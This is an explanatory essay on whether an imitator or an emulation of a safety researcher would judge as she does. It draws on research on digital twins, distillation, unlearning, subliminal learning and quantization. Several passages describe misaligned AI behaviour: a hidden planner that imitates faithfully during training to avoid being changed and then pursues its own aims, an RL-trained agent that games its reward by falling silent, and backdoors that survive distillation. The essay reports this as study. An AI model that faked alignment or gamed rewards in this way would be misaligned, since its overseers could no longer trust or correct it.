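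They answer that such a part would have no reason to believe it could affect people. During training, its choices have only ever changed a calculation inside the computer, before the prediction comes out. The simplest account of what its choices do therefore stops at the end of that calculation. The program may need to know a great deal about the Earth to predict humans, but that knowledge is different from a model in which its own choices change the Earth. Such a model would be more complicated, and nothing in the program's experience would favor it.

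They also consider the argument that a program able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which might start planning for itself. They reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A subroutine might work out which emails to send to get computers manufactured, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails. The program also only needs to imitate ordinary human planning, which they describe as a bit lazy and which doesn't involve using every available resource.

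A hidden planner might also imitate people faithfully during training to avoid being changed, and pursue its own aims afterward. Cohen and Hutter answer that the planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. That job takes no intelligence, they argue, so training should remove the planner and use its capacity for something more useful. They admit that this reply depends on the program's design and isn't conclusive. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* takes the less confident view that imitation with very large neural networks is probably not safe by default.

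These replies make it harder to assume that an imitator must have secret aims, but they don't show that it has the researcher's aims. A program could have no aims at all and still write her reports. Her colleagues would then have no reason to expect it to care about people outside the building, as she did.

### When the situation is new

Cohen has also written more pessimistically about how imitators generalize. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that start as imitators and are then trained to earn a reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalize such a program for straying too far from the original imitator's probabilities, hoping this will stop it from doing anything the imitated person would never do.

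A careful imitator can't rule out everything the person would never do. Any model of the researcher has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then switches to whatever earns the most reward. The variant fits her record as well as the original does, so only its extra complexity counts against it. If describing the switch takes 20 more bits of program, an ideal imitator that favors simpler models must give the variant at least 2<sup>-20</sup> of the original's weight, or about one part in a million. More of her reports won't reduce this fraction until the event occurs.

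Cohen and Hutter had dismissed a related worry by saying that it would be "curiously cumbersome" to model people as acting like humans in most contexts and like perfect optimizers in a few. The later analysis quantifies the added complexity of such a model, which can be small. An imitator that only samples from its probabilities would still very rarely switch from acting like a human to acting like an optimizer, but a program trained for reward can learn to switch every time.

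To test part of this, the team had an agent play a teacher in written conversations, starting from the language model Mixtral. The agent's reward rose with how positive the student's replies were, and there was a fixed limit on how far it could depart from Mixtral's probabilities. Under the looser of two limits, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the agent got an acceptable reward because empty replies counted as neutral. The agent partly learned to do this under the stricter limit too, even though that limit let it make a behavior certain only if Mixtral would show it in at least about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations.

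The experiment used a weak model and a crude reward, so it demonstrates only part of the theory. But the laboratory would take a similar risk if it trained its imitator further, for example by rewarding it for finishing reviews quickly. The program's resemblance to the researcher would then be weaker evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar hazard.

The earlier *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a possible remedy, an imitator that sometimes asks the person what to do. It keeps many models of her and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns it. Suppose the three leading models put the chance that she would flag a component at 90, 80 and 60 percent, and the chance that she would pass it at 10, 20 and 40 percent. The imitator flags it 60 percent of the time, passes it 10 percent of the time,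 and asks her the remaining 30 percent of the time.

They proved that events unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the imitator, provided her true way of choosing is among the models under consideration. The imitator also asks her for help less often over time. In a toy example, it replaced a travel agent whose clients quit if their restaurant recommendations were clearly wrong. Across 20 runs, it asked her for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, and no client quit.

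Nobody yet knows how to do this efficiently for a system as large as a language model. It also requires someone who can answer questions, though the retired researcher could still do so by telephone.

### A robot that always fails

Some imitators can't match the person however much data they have. Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, gives the example of a person who stacks some blocks in about three seconds 95 percent of the time, while the pile collapses the other 5 percent. A robot that needs ten seconds to stack the blocks can copy the person's failures but not the speed of the successes.

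If the robot's designers want it to do the same thing as the person as often as possible, it should fail every time. It then matches the person in the 5 percent of trials where the person fails, whereas the person never stacks the blocks slowly, so a slow success would never match. Several other natural measures of similarity also favor failure, which is absurd, because anyone would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly.

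Suppose the researcher's reviews approved 19 files out of 20 in a few lines and gave a long analysis of a subtle hazard in the other. An imitator that could write her approvals perfectly but not the analysis would match her most often by approving everything. The laboratory would much rather it wrote that something might be wrong and somebody else should look, even if she never wrote that in thirty years.

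So the engineers need a rule for which mismatches matter, and they can't get it just by measuring similarity to her. Christiano thinks the sensible fallback is to have the program maximize something, such as a human rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior. But the program is then trained for reward, and may learn to exploit the raters' mistakes. The emulation's engineers have the same difficulty, because an emulation with some synapses wrong can't match her exactly either, and they have to decide which errors to remove first.

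### What accuracy leaves open

A program that accurately predicts the researcher may work the way she does, but it doesn't have to. This is true even of programs that predict the artificial sources used in the experiments with transformers. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* notes that infinitely many hidden processes can generate exactly the same stream of symbols. According to the paper, a trained network should track the smallest of these, which may not be the one that produced the data.

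An imitator that gave the same answers as the researcher in every possible situation would be as safe to use as a complete, error-free table of her answers, but no finite set of trials could establish that it does. The trials already run give its users grounds for using it on familiar kinds of files. For a hazard nobody has seen before, they would need either evidence about how the imitator reaches its answers or a way to contact the researcher.

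## Language models made to answer as particular people

Researchers have built imitators of thousands of real people and checked how often the imitators give the same answers as the people. Most imitators use an existing language model without training it on the person. Engineers put the person's interview transcript or completed questionnaire into the prompt and instruct the model to answer new questions as that person would.

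In the best-known attempt, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants then completed several surveys, including the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

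The team has since rerun the study with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model received each person's interview and survey answers, except those it had to predict. It chose the person's exact answer to 72.8 percent of the General Social Survey questions. The participants repeated their first answers 79.5 percent of the time.

### Eighty-five percent of what?

Someone who reports "a great deal" of confidence in the courts today may report "only some" in two weeks, and it seems unfair to mark an imitator down for missing that change. Researchers therefore often divide the imitator's accuracy by the rate at which the person repeats her own answers. If an imitator matches 68 percent of a woman's answers, and she repeats 80 percent of them when asked again, the reported score is 68/80, or 85 percent.

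The original 2024 study reported a score of 85 percent, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns that this is not the percentage of answers that matched. The imitator in the example gets nearly one answer in three wrong.

Dividing also makes a poor imitator look good. In the rerun, a program that used no information about the person and gave everyone the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3 percent of the time, which becomes 75 percent after division. It is more informative to measure how much of the distance from 59.3 to 79.5 percent an imitator covers. Claude covered about two thirds of it with the interview and survey answers together, half with the interview alone, and almost none with only demographic facts such as age, race and party.

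An imitator can also match a person's answers more often than the person does. Suppose a man answers yes to a question on a random 90 percent of occasions. Two of his answers will match 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 82 percent of the time. A program that always answers yes will match him 90 percent of the time, for a score of 90/82, or 110 percent. An imitator can therefore reach 100 percent by always giving a person's usual answer, even on days when the person would have said something else.

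### Averages, rankings and answers

Suppose three colleagues rate a hazard at 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale. If their imitators all answer 4, they match the group average but show no differences between the colleagues. If the imitators answer 4, 5 and 6, they rank the colleagues correctly but overstate the group's average concern and match only one person's answer.

To hand the safety researcher's work to a copy, the laboratory needs the copy to answer questions that nobody has asked her as she herself would. A staff survey would need only the average answer, and finding the most cautious reviewer would need only a ranking of the reviewers.

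Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, created a public dataset for testing imitators of individuals, which they call digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions and repeated 88 of them in a fourth. On those 88 questions, people scored 81.7 percent when their answers were compared with their own earlier ones. The twins scored 71.7 percent, or 88 percent of that score. The scoring allows partial credit, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 83 percent for that question. Random guessing scored 59 percent.

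A larger team then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the twins scored 74.8 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for the same model given no information about the person.

Peng and colleagues also measured, for each outcome, how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people. The correlation averaged 0.20, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship. If the answers follow a bell curve, the twins' answers at that correlation would correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56 percent of the time. The team also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no real improvement.

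Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a ratio of 88 percent and a correlation of 0.20 can both be correct. They compared the twins with a program that gives everyone the average of other people's answers to the same question. The program did better than the imitators in all four datasets they examined, including Twin-2K-500. They didn't examine the Claude imitators, which did much better than a similar baseline.

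| Who answers | General Social Survey, exact matches | Twin-2K-500, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| A program that gives everyone the typical answer | 59.3% | 75.6% |
| The imitator | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| The person, asked again | 79.5% | 81.6% |

The Twin-2K-500 figures come from Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the original scoring, so they differ slightly from the published ones.

Ahn and colleagues then looked at how each person's answers differed from the average. About 61 percent of this variation persisted when people answered again, and the rest was noise. Most of the persistent part was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The twins recovered only about a tenth of this stable, question-specific part, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent.

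When researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, its answers to the new studies became almost as varied as the participants' own, but it became worse at predicting which person would give which answer.

The twins' mistakes also tended to be systematic. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to people's. The twins were more likely than people to think that others can be trusted, more accepting of hiring algorithms, better informed and more rational. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine with a 5 percent chance of killing the recipient, against a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of the twins.

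If an imitator of the researcher had the same tendency, its answers would drift toward those the model would give if asked to play a sensible reviewer. That might be harmless on most files, because a sensible reviewer would agree with her. But her colleagues trust her partly because she has sometimes seen problems that other sensible people missed.

### When the record bears on the question

In the table, the Claude imitators were 13.5 points more accurate than the typical answer, while the Twin-2K-500 imitators were about 3 points less accurate. The scoring differs, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a newer model, but the questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of their General Social Survey questions and some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins captured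 individual differences far better on questions about which policies people supported than on other questions. The twins' prompts already included each person's party and political ideology.

The economic games were a harder test, because a life story is little help in predicting how someone will divide money with a stranger. Even when Claude had the interviews and surveys, its predictions were no closer to people's choices than the average choice was. The participants' own choices two weeks later were considerably closer to their original ones.

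These results are fairly encouraging for routine reviews. Thirty years of reports on hazards are much more relevant to the next hazard than an interview is to an economic game. But an unfamiliar hazard would lie outside the training data, and imitators have done badly on cases outside theirs. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that others had trained on answers from 170 social science experiments. It accounted for 7.6 percent of the individual variation in those experiments, but only 0.7 percent in 40 new ones.

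A model may reach a correct answer by a different process than the person would. Park and colleagues describe a participant who mentions being enrolled in school. The model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job, and so no supervisor at work. The student would give the same answer without inferring anything, because she knows whether she has a supervisor.

Wrong answers can reveal more about how answers are produced. Toubia and colleagues showed people either a high or a low number, then asked them to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number pulled people's estimates toward it but had no such effect on the twins, 98.8 percent of which gave the correct answer, 54. The twins were evidently using the model's knowledge, although they had been told to answer as people who mostly lacked it.

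The researcher's colleagues might not notice such differences by talking to the imitator. For *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the lead author built an imitator of himself from ten years of private messages. His friends and colleagues then chatted with him and the imitator, without being told which was which, and tried to pick him out. They chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing, even though the imitator used an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

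People were hardly better at spotting human impostors. When groups of three friends played the same game without a machine, they identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds. They relied mostly on cues such as vocabulary and typing habits, and seldom on values. The conversations tested judgment very little, since they lasted ten minutes at most and concerned problems such as getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper. Still, colleagues' feeling that an imitator sounds like the researcher is weak evidence that it would review a file as she would.

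### What the record leaves open

The researcher's reports contain the reasons she chose to write down, but not the suspicions she dismissed. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could pick up a person's way of thinking from published work. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers, gave models each person's papers on earlier topics, and asked how that person would approach a newer topic.

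Three doctoral students judged 100 of GPT-5.1's attempts and found that it had carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 2 percent of them. In about half, it had only imitated the earlier work. The judges agreed only moderately, and a published introduction is a tidied-up account of how a researcher reached an idea. Still, the laboratory would ask for much the same thing, since it wants the researcher's approach applied to a problem she never wrote about.

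An imitator can also supply reasons that the person didn't have. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 women in India whether they would buy three sunscreens, and why. The women's own reasons made it much easier to predict their ratings. But on 30 difficult cases, predictions that used a model's guesses at their reasons were worse than predictions that used no reasons. The models often repeated a product's selling points, even for women who had rejected the product because they didn't believe those claims. The study was small, and the women gave their reasons only after their ratings, so the stated reasons may not have been the real causes.

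A model can also reach much the same verdict as a person while judging other people's motives differently. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models about a doctor who reports a colleague for false billing. In their earlier work, five models ranked the doctor's moral character much as people did but attributed kinder motives to him. Four recent Claude models also attributed less self-interest and intent to harm to him than people did. These models were playing invented respondents, so the result doesn't show how a copy of a particular person would behave. But if the researcher's imitator had the same tendency, it might accept a supplier's explanation for a missing test result when she would have suspected a cover-up.

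Rare decisions are hard to test. Suppose the researcher refused to sign three times in thirty years. Engineers could leave those three files out of the record and check whether the imitator refuses too. But an imitator that gets only 37 percent of such cases right would still have a 5 percent chance of refusing all three (0.37<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.05). Removing the files also removes the best examples of how she refuses. Engineers also can't measure her self-agreement for comparison, because nobody can put her back in her office with the director two weeks later to see whether she would refuse again.

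Survey researchers often discard refusals before they score an imitator. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares simulated answers with those of real respondents, but excludes people who opted out of a question. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) examines how closely models' values match those of Europeans. The two questions that people most often left unanswered concerned their position on the left–right scale and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. At least one model also refused to answer each one, so the main analysis omits both. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of opinions, but the scores don't show whether a model declines to answer when the person would have.

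When an imitator does refuse, the refusal may have nothing to do with the person. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) describes an abortion survey in which a small Llama model played 627 invented respondents and refused to answer for 8 to 10 percent of them. In some refusals, the model wrote that it could not create content promoting abortion, which sounds like a developer's rule rather than a respondent's reluctance. The laboratory's imitator might similarly refuse to discuss a dangerous chemical that the researcher would discuss freely, and then sign the form that she would refuse to sign.

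## Neural networks copied by their weights and by their outputs

Engineers can make both an emulation and an imitator of an artificial neural network and compare them, which nobody can yet do for a person. A network is an arrangement of simple units plus a long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each unit affects the others. Copying all the weights into the same arrangement copies the mechanism exactly. The copy does the same calculations as the original, so it has the same faults and gives the same answers, even to questions nobody has thought of.

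In *distillation*, engineers train a new network, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. The student learns from text that the teacher generated, or from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Training never compares the two networks' weights. Developers routinely distill large models because a smaller student costs less to run.

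Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2, an early language model (the teacher), with a distilled version about two thirds its size (the student). They gave both models lists of rising numbers to continue, and disabled parts of each model to find out which ones mattered. The student combined several functions into single parts and depended more heavily on fewer parts. It had no counterpart to one part of the teacher that tracked earlier numbers in the list. The teacher typically made the correct next number about 450 times as likely as a repeat of the last one, and the student made it about 40 times as likely.

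A smaller network has to economize, so some of these changes may come from its size and not from distillation itself.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with the same layout and the same output. Each network takes the position of a point and returns a color. Coloring every point produces a picture, and because the network does nothing else, the picture is a complete record of its behavior.

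The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more favorites, and the site generated new pictures by slightly altering the networks that produced the favorites. After many rounds, one line of networks produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then gave random weights to a network with the same layout and trained it to reproduce the skull picture's colors, point by point. The resulting picture looks the same as the original.

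The team drew what every unit computed as a small picture to see how each network built its full picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate units handle the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network shows no sign of symmetry until its last layer. The team calls its organization "fractured", because it works out the two sides of the face separately, and "entangled", because features that should be independent affect one another.

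The team also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight makes the mouth taller or shorter and changing another makes the skull wink, but the picture is still a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. The team chose which examples to print, but it describes them as typical and has published the full set.

Kumar and colleagues liken the bred network to a human brain and the trained one to a language model that mimics it, though they call the analogy imperfect. A fractured mechanism would do no harm if the laboratory had tested its imitator on everything and never altered it. But engineers would probably want to update the imitator when a new kind of hazard appeared. In a network like the trained skull network, an adjustment for one hazard could spoil its judgment of others.

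The disorder may come from aiming at a fixed target, which an imitator has to do, rather than from copying itself. The ancestors of the bred network were symmetric before they looked like a face, and looked like a face before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on earlier ones. The trained network was fitted to the finished picture from the start. As evidence for this explanation, Kumar and colleagues cite older work in which networks evolved by the same method as Picbreeder's, but toward a fixed picture, and came out more bloated than the originals.

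The trained network also learned only one picture. The paper acknowledges that a network trained on a vast number of skulls might discover that skulls are symmetric. GPT-3, for instance, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, whereas the later GPT-4 could do both. GPT-4 may have a single method of adding, or just separate methods for more kinds of object.

Networks with different internals can also have the same overall score but disagree about individual cases. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, and the other did the reverse. Both then received the same training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points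 of each other in accuracy but gave different answers for about 3 percent of the images. An imitator might likewise make mistakes as rarely as the researcher does, but on different files.

Two networks that give the same output for every input can still react differently to a fault. For example, one network might double a number by multiplying it by 2 and then by 1, and another by multiplying it by 0.01 and then by 200. If a fault adds 0.1 between the steps, the first network's output is off by 0.1 and the second's by 20. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows mathematically, for a simple class of networks, that networks computing the same function can differ in how they represent information and how sensitive they are to noise.

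### Korean that stays in the weights

Developers sometimes want to remove an ability from a model, such as the ability to help write cyberweapons. *Unlearning* methods train the model until it no longer shows the ability. Often the ability is still latent, meaning that a little further training restores it.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests whether matching outputs is enough to remove an ability. The researchers trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new network with random weights to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until there was almost no difference. After this, all three models behaved as if they had never learned Korean.

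The team then trained each model on Korean text for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model regained the language quickly, while the fresh network was about as slow as the English-only model, which was learning Korean for the first time. The team got the same result with arithmetic when it removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. Before the retraining, no one could have told from the models' outputs alone which one had previously learned Korean.

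Developers rarely have a model that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary unlearning methods. The best one cut the arithmetic model's accuracy at multiplication and division from 87 percent to about 1 percent, while accuracy at addition and subtraction fell only from 87 to about 80 percent. The team then distilled this model into a fresh network. The student relearned multiplication much more slowly than its teacher, so most of the teacher's latent ability had not passed to it.

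The team also made networks partway between the two kinds of copy. They mixed the teacher's weights with random numbers and then used distillation to repair the damage:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random numbers

β sets the size of the random numbers, and α sets how much of the teacher's weights they replace. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α is 0 and keeps nothing of the teacher's weights when α is 1. As α rose, the students took longer to relearn the lost ability. For Korean, the time rose roughly linearly, but for arithmetic the benefit was substantial only once α reached about 0.55.

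These models were small, with 100 to 300 million weights. When the team tried the method on a model with about 2 billion weights, relearning was again slower, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5 percent. The team attributes the drop to too little distillation.

Suppose the researcher studied radiochemistry at twenty and hasn't used it since. She would fail an exam in it today, but she could recover most of it in a week if she needed it for a case. An accurate emulation of her could do the same. Her reports contain no radiochemistry, so an imitator couldn't learn any from them.

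Suppose she used to cut corners as a young engineer and trained herself out of it after an accident. The habit may still be latent in her brain, and a few years of pressure might bring it back, both in her and in her emulation. But her reports from the thirty years since the accident show only careful work, so an imitator trained on them wouldn't get the habit from her.

Copying outputs can therefore lose hidden faults as well as hidden strengths, while copying the mechanism keeps both. Which is better depends on whether the laboratory expects the parts of her that nobody has seen to do more good or more harm. Engineers who distilled an emulation to save money would be copying outputs again.

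However, distillation does not reliably remove faults. A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) reports that some backdoors survive distillation but respond to a different range of inputs in the student.

### A taste for cats in a list of numbers

A student model can also pick up a trait that its teacher's outputs don't seem to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student on the rest without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often named the teacher's. This generally happened when both came from the same base model (the model developers start from before any special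 training), but not when their base models differed.

A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, can show why the starting point matters. The number it outputs is *a* + *b*, and its preference for cats depends on *a* alone. Both weights begin at 1. Raising *a* to 2 produces a teacher with a stronger preference for cats, and also raises its output from 2 to 3. A student that begins with both weights at 1 is then trained to output 3. Standard training raises both weights equally, to 1.5, which moves the student halfway to the teacher's preference for cats even though its training data never mentioned them. If the output depended on *b* and a third weight instead, the same training would leave *a* unchanged. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for students that start with the same weights as their teachers.

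Later experiments have complicated the claim that both models must share a base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia, a family of small language models. Some of these models started from the same random weights, some were trained on the same text in the same order, and some shared neither. The team compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference.

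| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the rise in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. Chance alone would rarely produce a figure above about 2 percent, so the 19 percent means that even models that had neither in common passed something on, though usually very little. When the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written numbers, those that shared its base model had no consistent advantage.

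Tang and colleagues also found that number frequencies alone can carry part of the hidden signal. They replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number came up about as often as it had in the teacher's. These lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in another family of models.

Researchers have disputed how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it comes from LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They also found that the effect depends on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when testers included the opening instruction from its training, and in 13 percent when they left it out. An untrained model mentioned wolves in 9 percent.

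In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree that small add-ons strengthen the effect, but conclude that LoRA isn't essential. After training on about 26,000 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights could all change. With enough additional lists, students trained this second way pick up the preference too. Feng and colleagues suspect that anything that pushes training toward simple solutions helps a hidden preference spread.

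Abilities can spread this way too, not just trivial traits such as animal preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. The two had the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible reason for this pattern. It argues that a teacher's preference shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that part of this shift has its usual effects only in the same model.

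The researcher's reports might also contain traces of her traits that no reader would notice, such as how often she chooses "may" over "will". An imitator could learn to write "may" as often as she does, but the experiments give little reason to expect it to pick up her caution too, because it isn't built like her. It could, however, pick up traits from another language model. Thirty years of reports is not much text, so engineers might have a model write more training examples in her style. If that model had the same base as the imitator, the imitator could learn the model's hidden traits from those examples, even after careful filtering.

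### Rounding away a late lesson

Engineers sometimes deliberately copy a network's weights inexactly, rounding them to a few possible values to save memory. This usually does the model little harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded the weights of models that had unlearned a set of news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Before rounding, the models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After rounding to 16 values, they retained 83 percent. Rounding to 256 values changed little.

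This happens because unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 8 to 11. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 25 turns both values into 0, so the change disappears. Rounding to steps of about 1.6 keeps them different. The coarsely rounded copy is therefore very close to a rounded copy of the model before unlearning. Models that had never been trained on the articles or novels scored about the same before and after rounding, so rounding only brought back what was still in the weights.

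Later unlearning methods withstand rounding better. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the problem to forgetting that depends on very exact weights, and proposes a way to reduce that dependence. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), coarse rounding raised a model's score for reproducing forgotten news articles by less than 5 points out of 100 and left its score for books almost unchanged. Whether a coarsely rounded copy keeps a late change therefore depends on how the change was made.

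The rounded models are partly faithful copies. They keep the original's mechanism, with slightly less precise weights, and most of its abilities. Rounding undoes small recent changes to the weights but leaves older, larger ones in place.

If the researcher became careful after the accident through many slight adjustments to an old habit that stayed intact, an emulation with this kind of error might keep the habit and lose the adjustments. It would then resemble her at twenty-five, before she had earned anyone's trust. Nobody knows whether brains store such lessons this way, and a later lesson might just as well involve large changes that a rough copy would keep.

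### From networks to people

The experiments with networks are unusually well controlled because engineers have the original's weights. They can copy every weight, choose how much error to add, and compare the result with the original as often as they like. Brain emulators would have to work out the connections from photographs and estimate much of the rest. Rounding a network's weights shifts each one by at most half a step of known size, but an emulation could be missing whole classes of signal or have the wrong value for one receptor everywhere, and such systematic errors may be much harder to find. So the rounding experiments show that a nearly exact copy can lose something important, but they can't show what a particular emulation would lose.

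An imitator of the researcher also differs from the students in these experiments, because her brain never had starting weights that engineers could load into the imitator. Even the Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and training order had the same size and design and were trained on the same text. A language model and a person have far less in common, so her hidden traits are unlikely to pass into the imitator through unrelated sentences.

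Engineers would almost certainly build her imitator from an existing language model rather than a fresh network. In that respect it would resemble the formerly bilingual model, which matched the English-only model's outputs but still had Korean in its weights. The imitator might lack her old habit of cutting corners but have latent habits from the language model that she never had. Further training, even for a harmless purpose, could bring them out. The laboratory would know her record well but could not learn about those habits from it.

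An imitator might do better if engineers gave it some information about the original's mechanism. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tried this with two language models on a task that required remembering which object was in which box. They used an existing method to find the parts of the teacher that contributed most to its answers. They then trained a smaller student to match both the teacher's answers and the activity in those parts. To decide which parts of the student should match which parts of the teacher, they paired parts whose removal lowered the two models' scores by similar amounts. The student got 82 percent of the questions right, compared with 78 percent for a student trained on answers alone and 85 percent for the teacher.

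When Wadhwa and colleagues paired the parts at random, the student got only 63 percent right, down from 72 percent before this training. Information about the mechanism helped only when they knew which parts corresponded. To do the same for the researcher, engineers would have to match parts of her brain with parts of a language model without removing pieces of her brain to see what went wrong.

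## The virtual fly and the worm brain that walked like a fly

Engineers can also combine the two kinds of copy by emulating part of a nervous system and training a network to do the rest. This can make it hard to tell which part produces the copy's behavior, as a dispute in 2026 showed. In March, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked toward some banana, stopped to clean itself and then ate. The chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fly. Neuroscientists objected, and one group responded by using a worm's brain to make a fly's body walk.

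### A brain model with one free number

The brain in the video came from earlier academic work. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the connectome of one adult female fly, a brain map called FlyWire, into a program that covers about 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

Each simulated neuron has a voltage *v*, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an incoming signal *g*. With time in milliseconds, they change as follows:

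20 × d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* + 52)

5 × d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

The signal pulls the voltage up or down and fades within a few milliseconds, then the voltage drifts back to rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike and resets. A spike from an excitatory neuron raises *g* in each neuron it reaches by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and a spike from an inhibitory neuron lowers it by the same amount. By these equations, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 or more synapses. Otherwise, several spikes have to arrive close together.

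The synapse counts came from the map, and software predicted from the microscope images whether each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory. The model describes every neuron with the same few numbers, whereas Schons thinks an emulation needs hundreds for each one. The team took these numbers from earlier research, except for the 0.275, which it was free to adjust, and it did not train the model to behave like a fly.

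A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When the team made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

The model also predicted things nobody knew. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to slightly salty food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, except when the sugar signal was very strong. The team then engineered live flies whose Ir94e neurons switched on under light, and found both the suppression and the exception.

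In a larger test, the team switched on 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of those made live flies extend the proboscis. So did 4 of the 95 types that the model predicted would not make MN9 fire.

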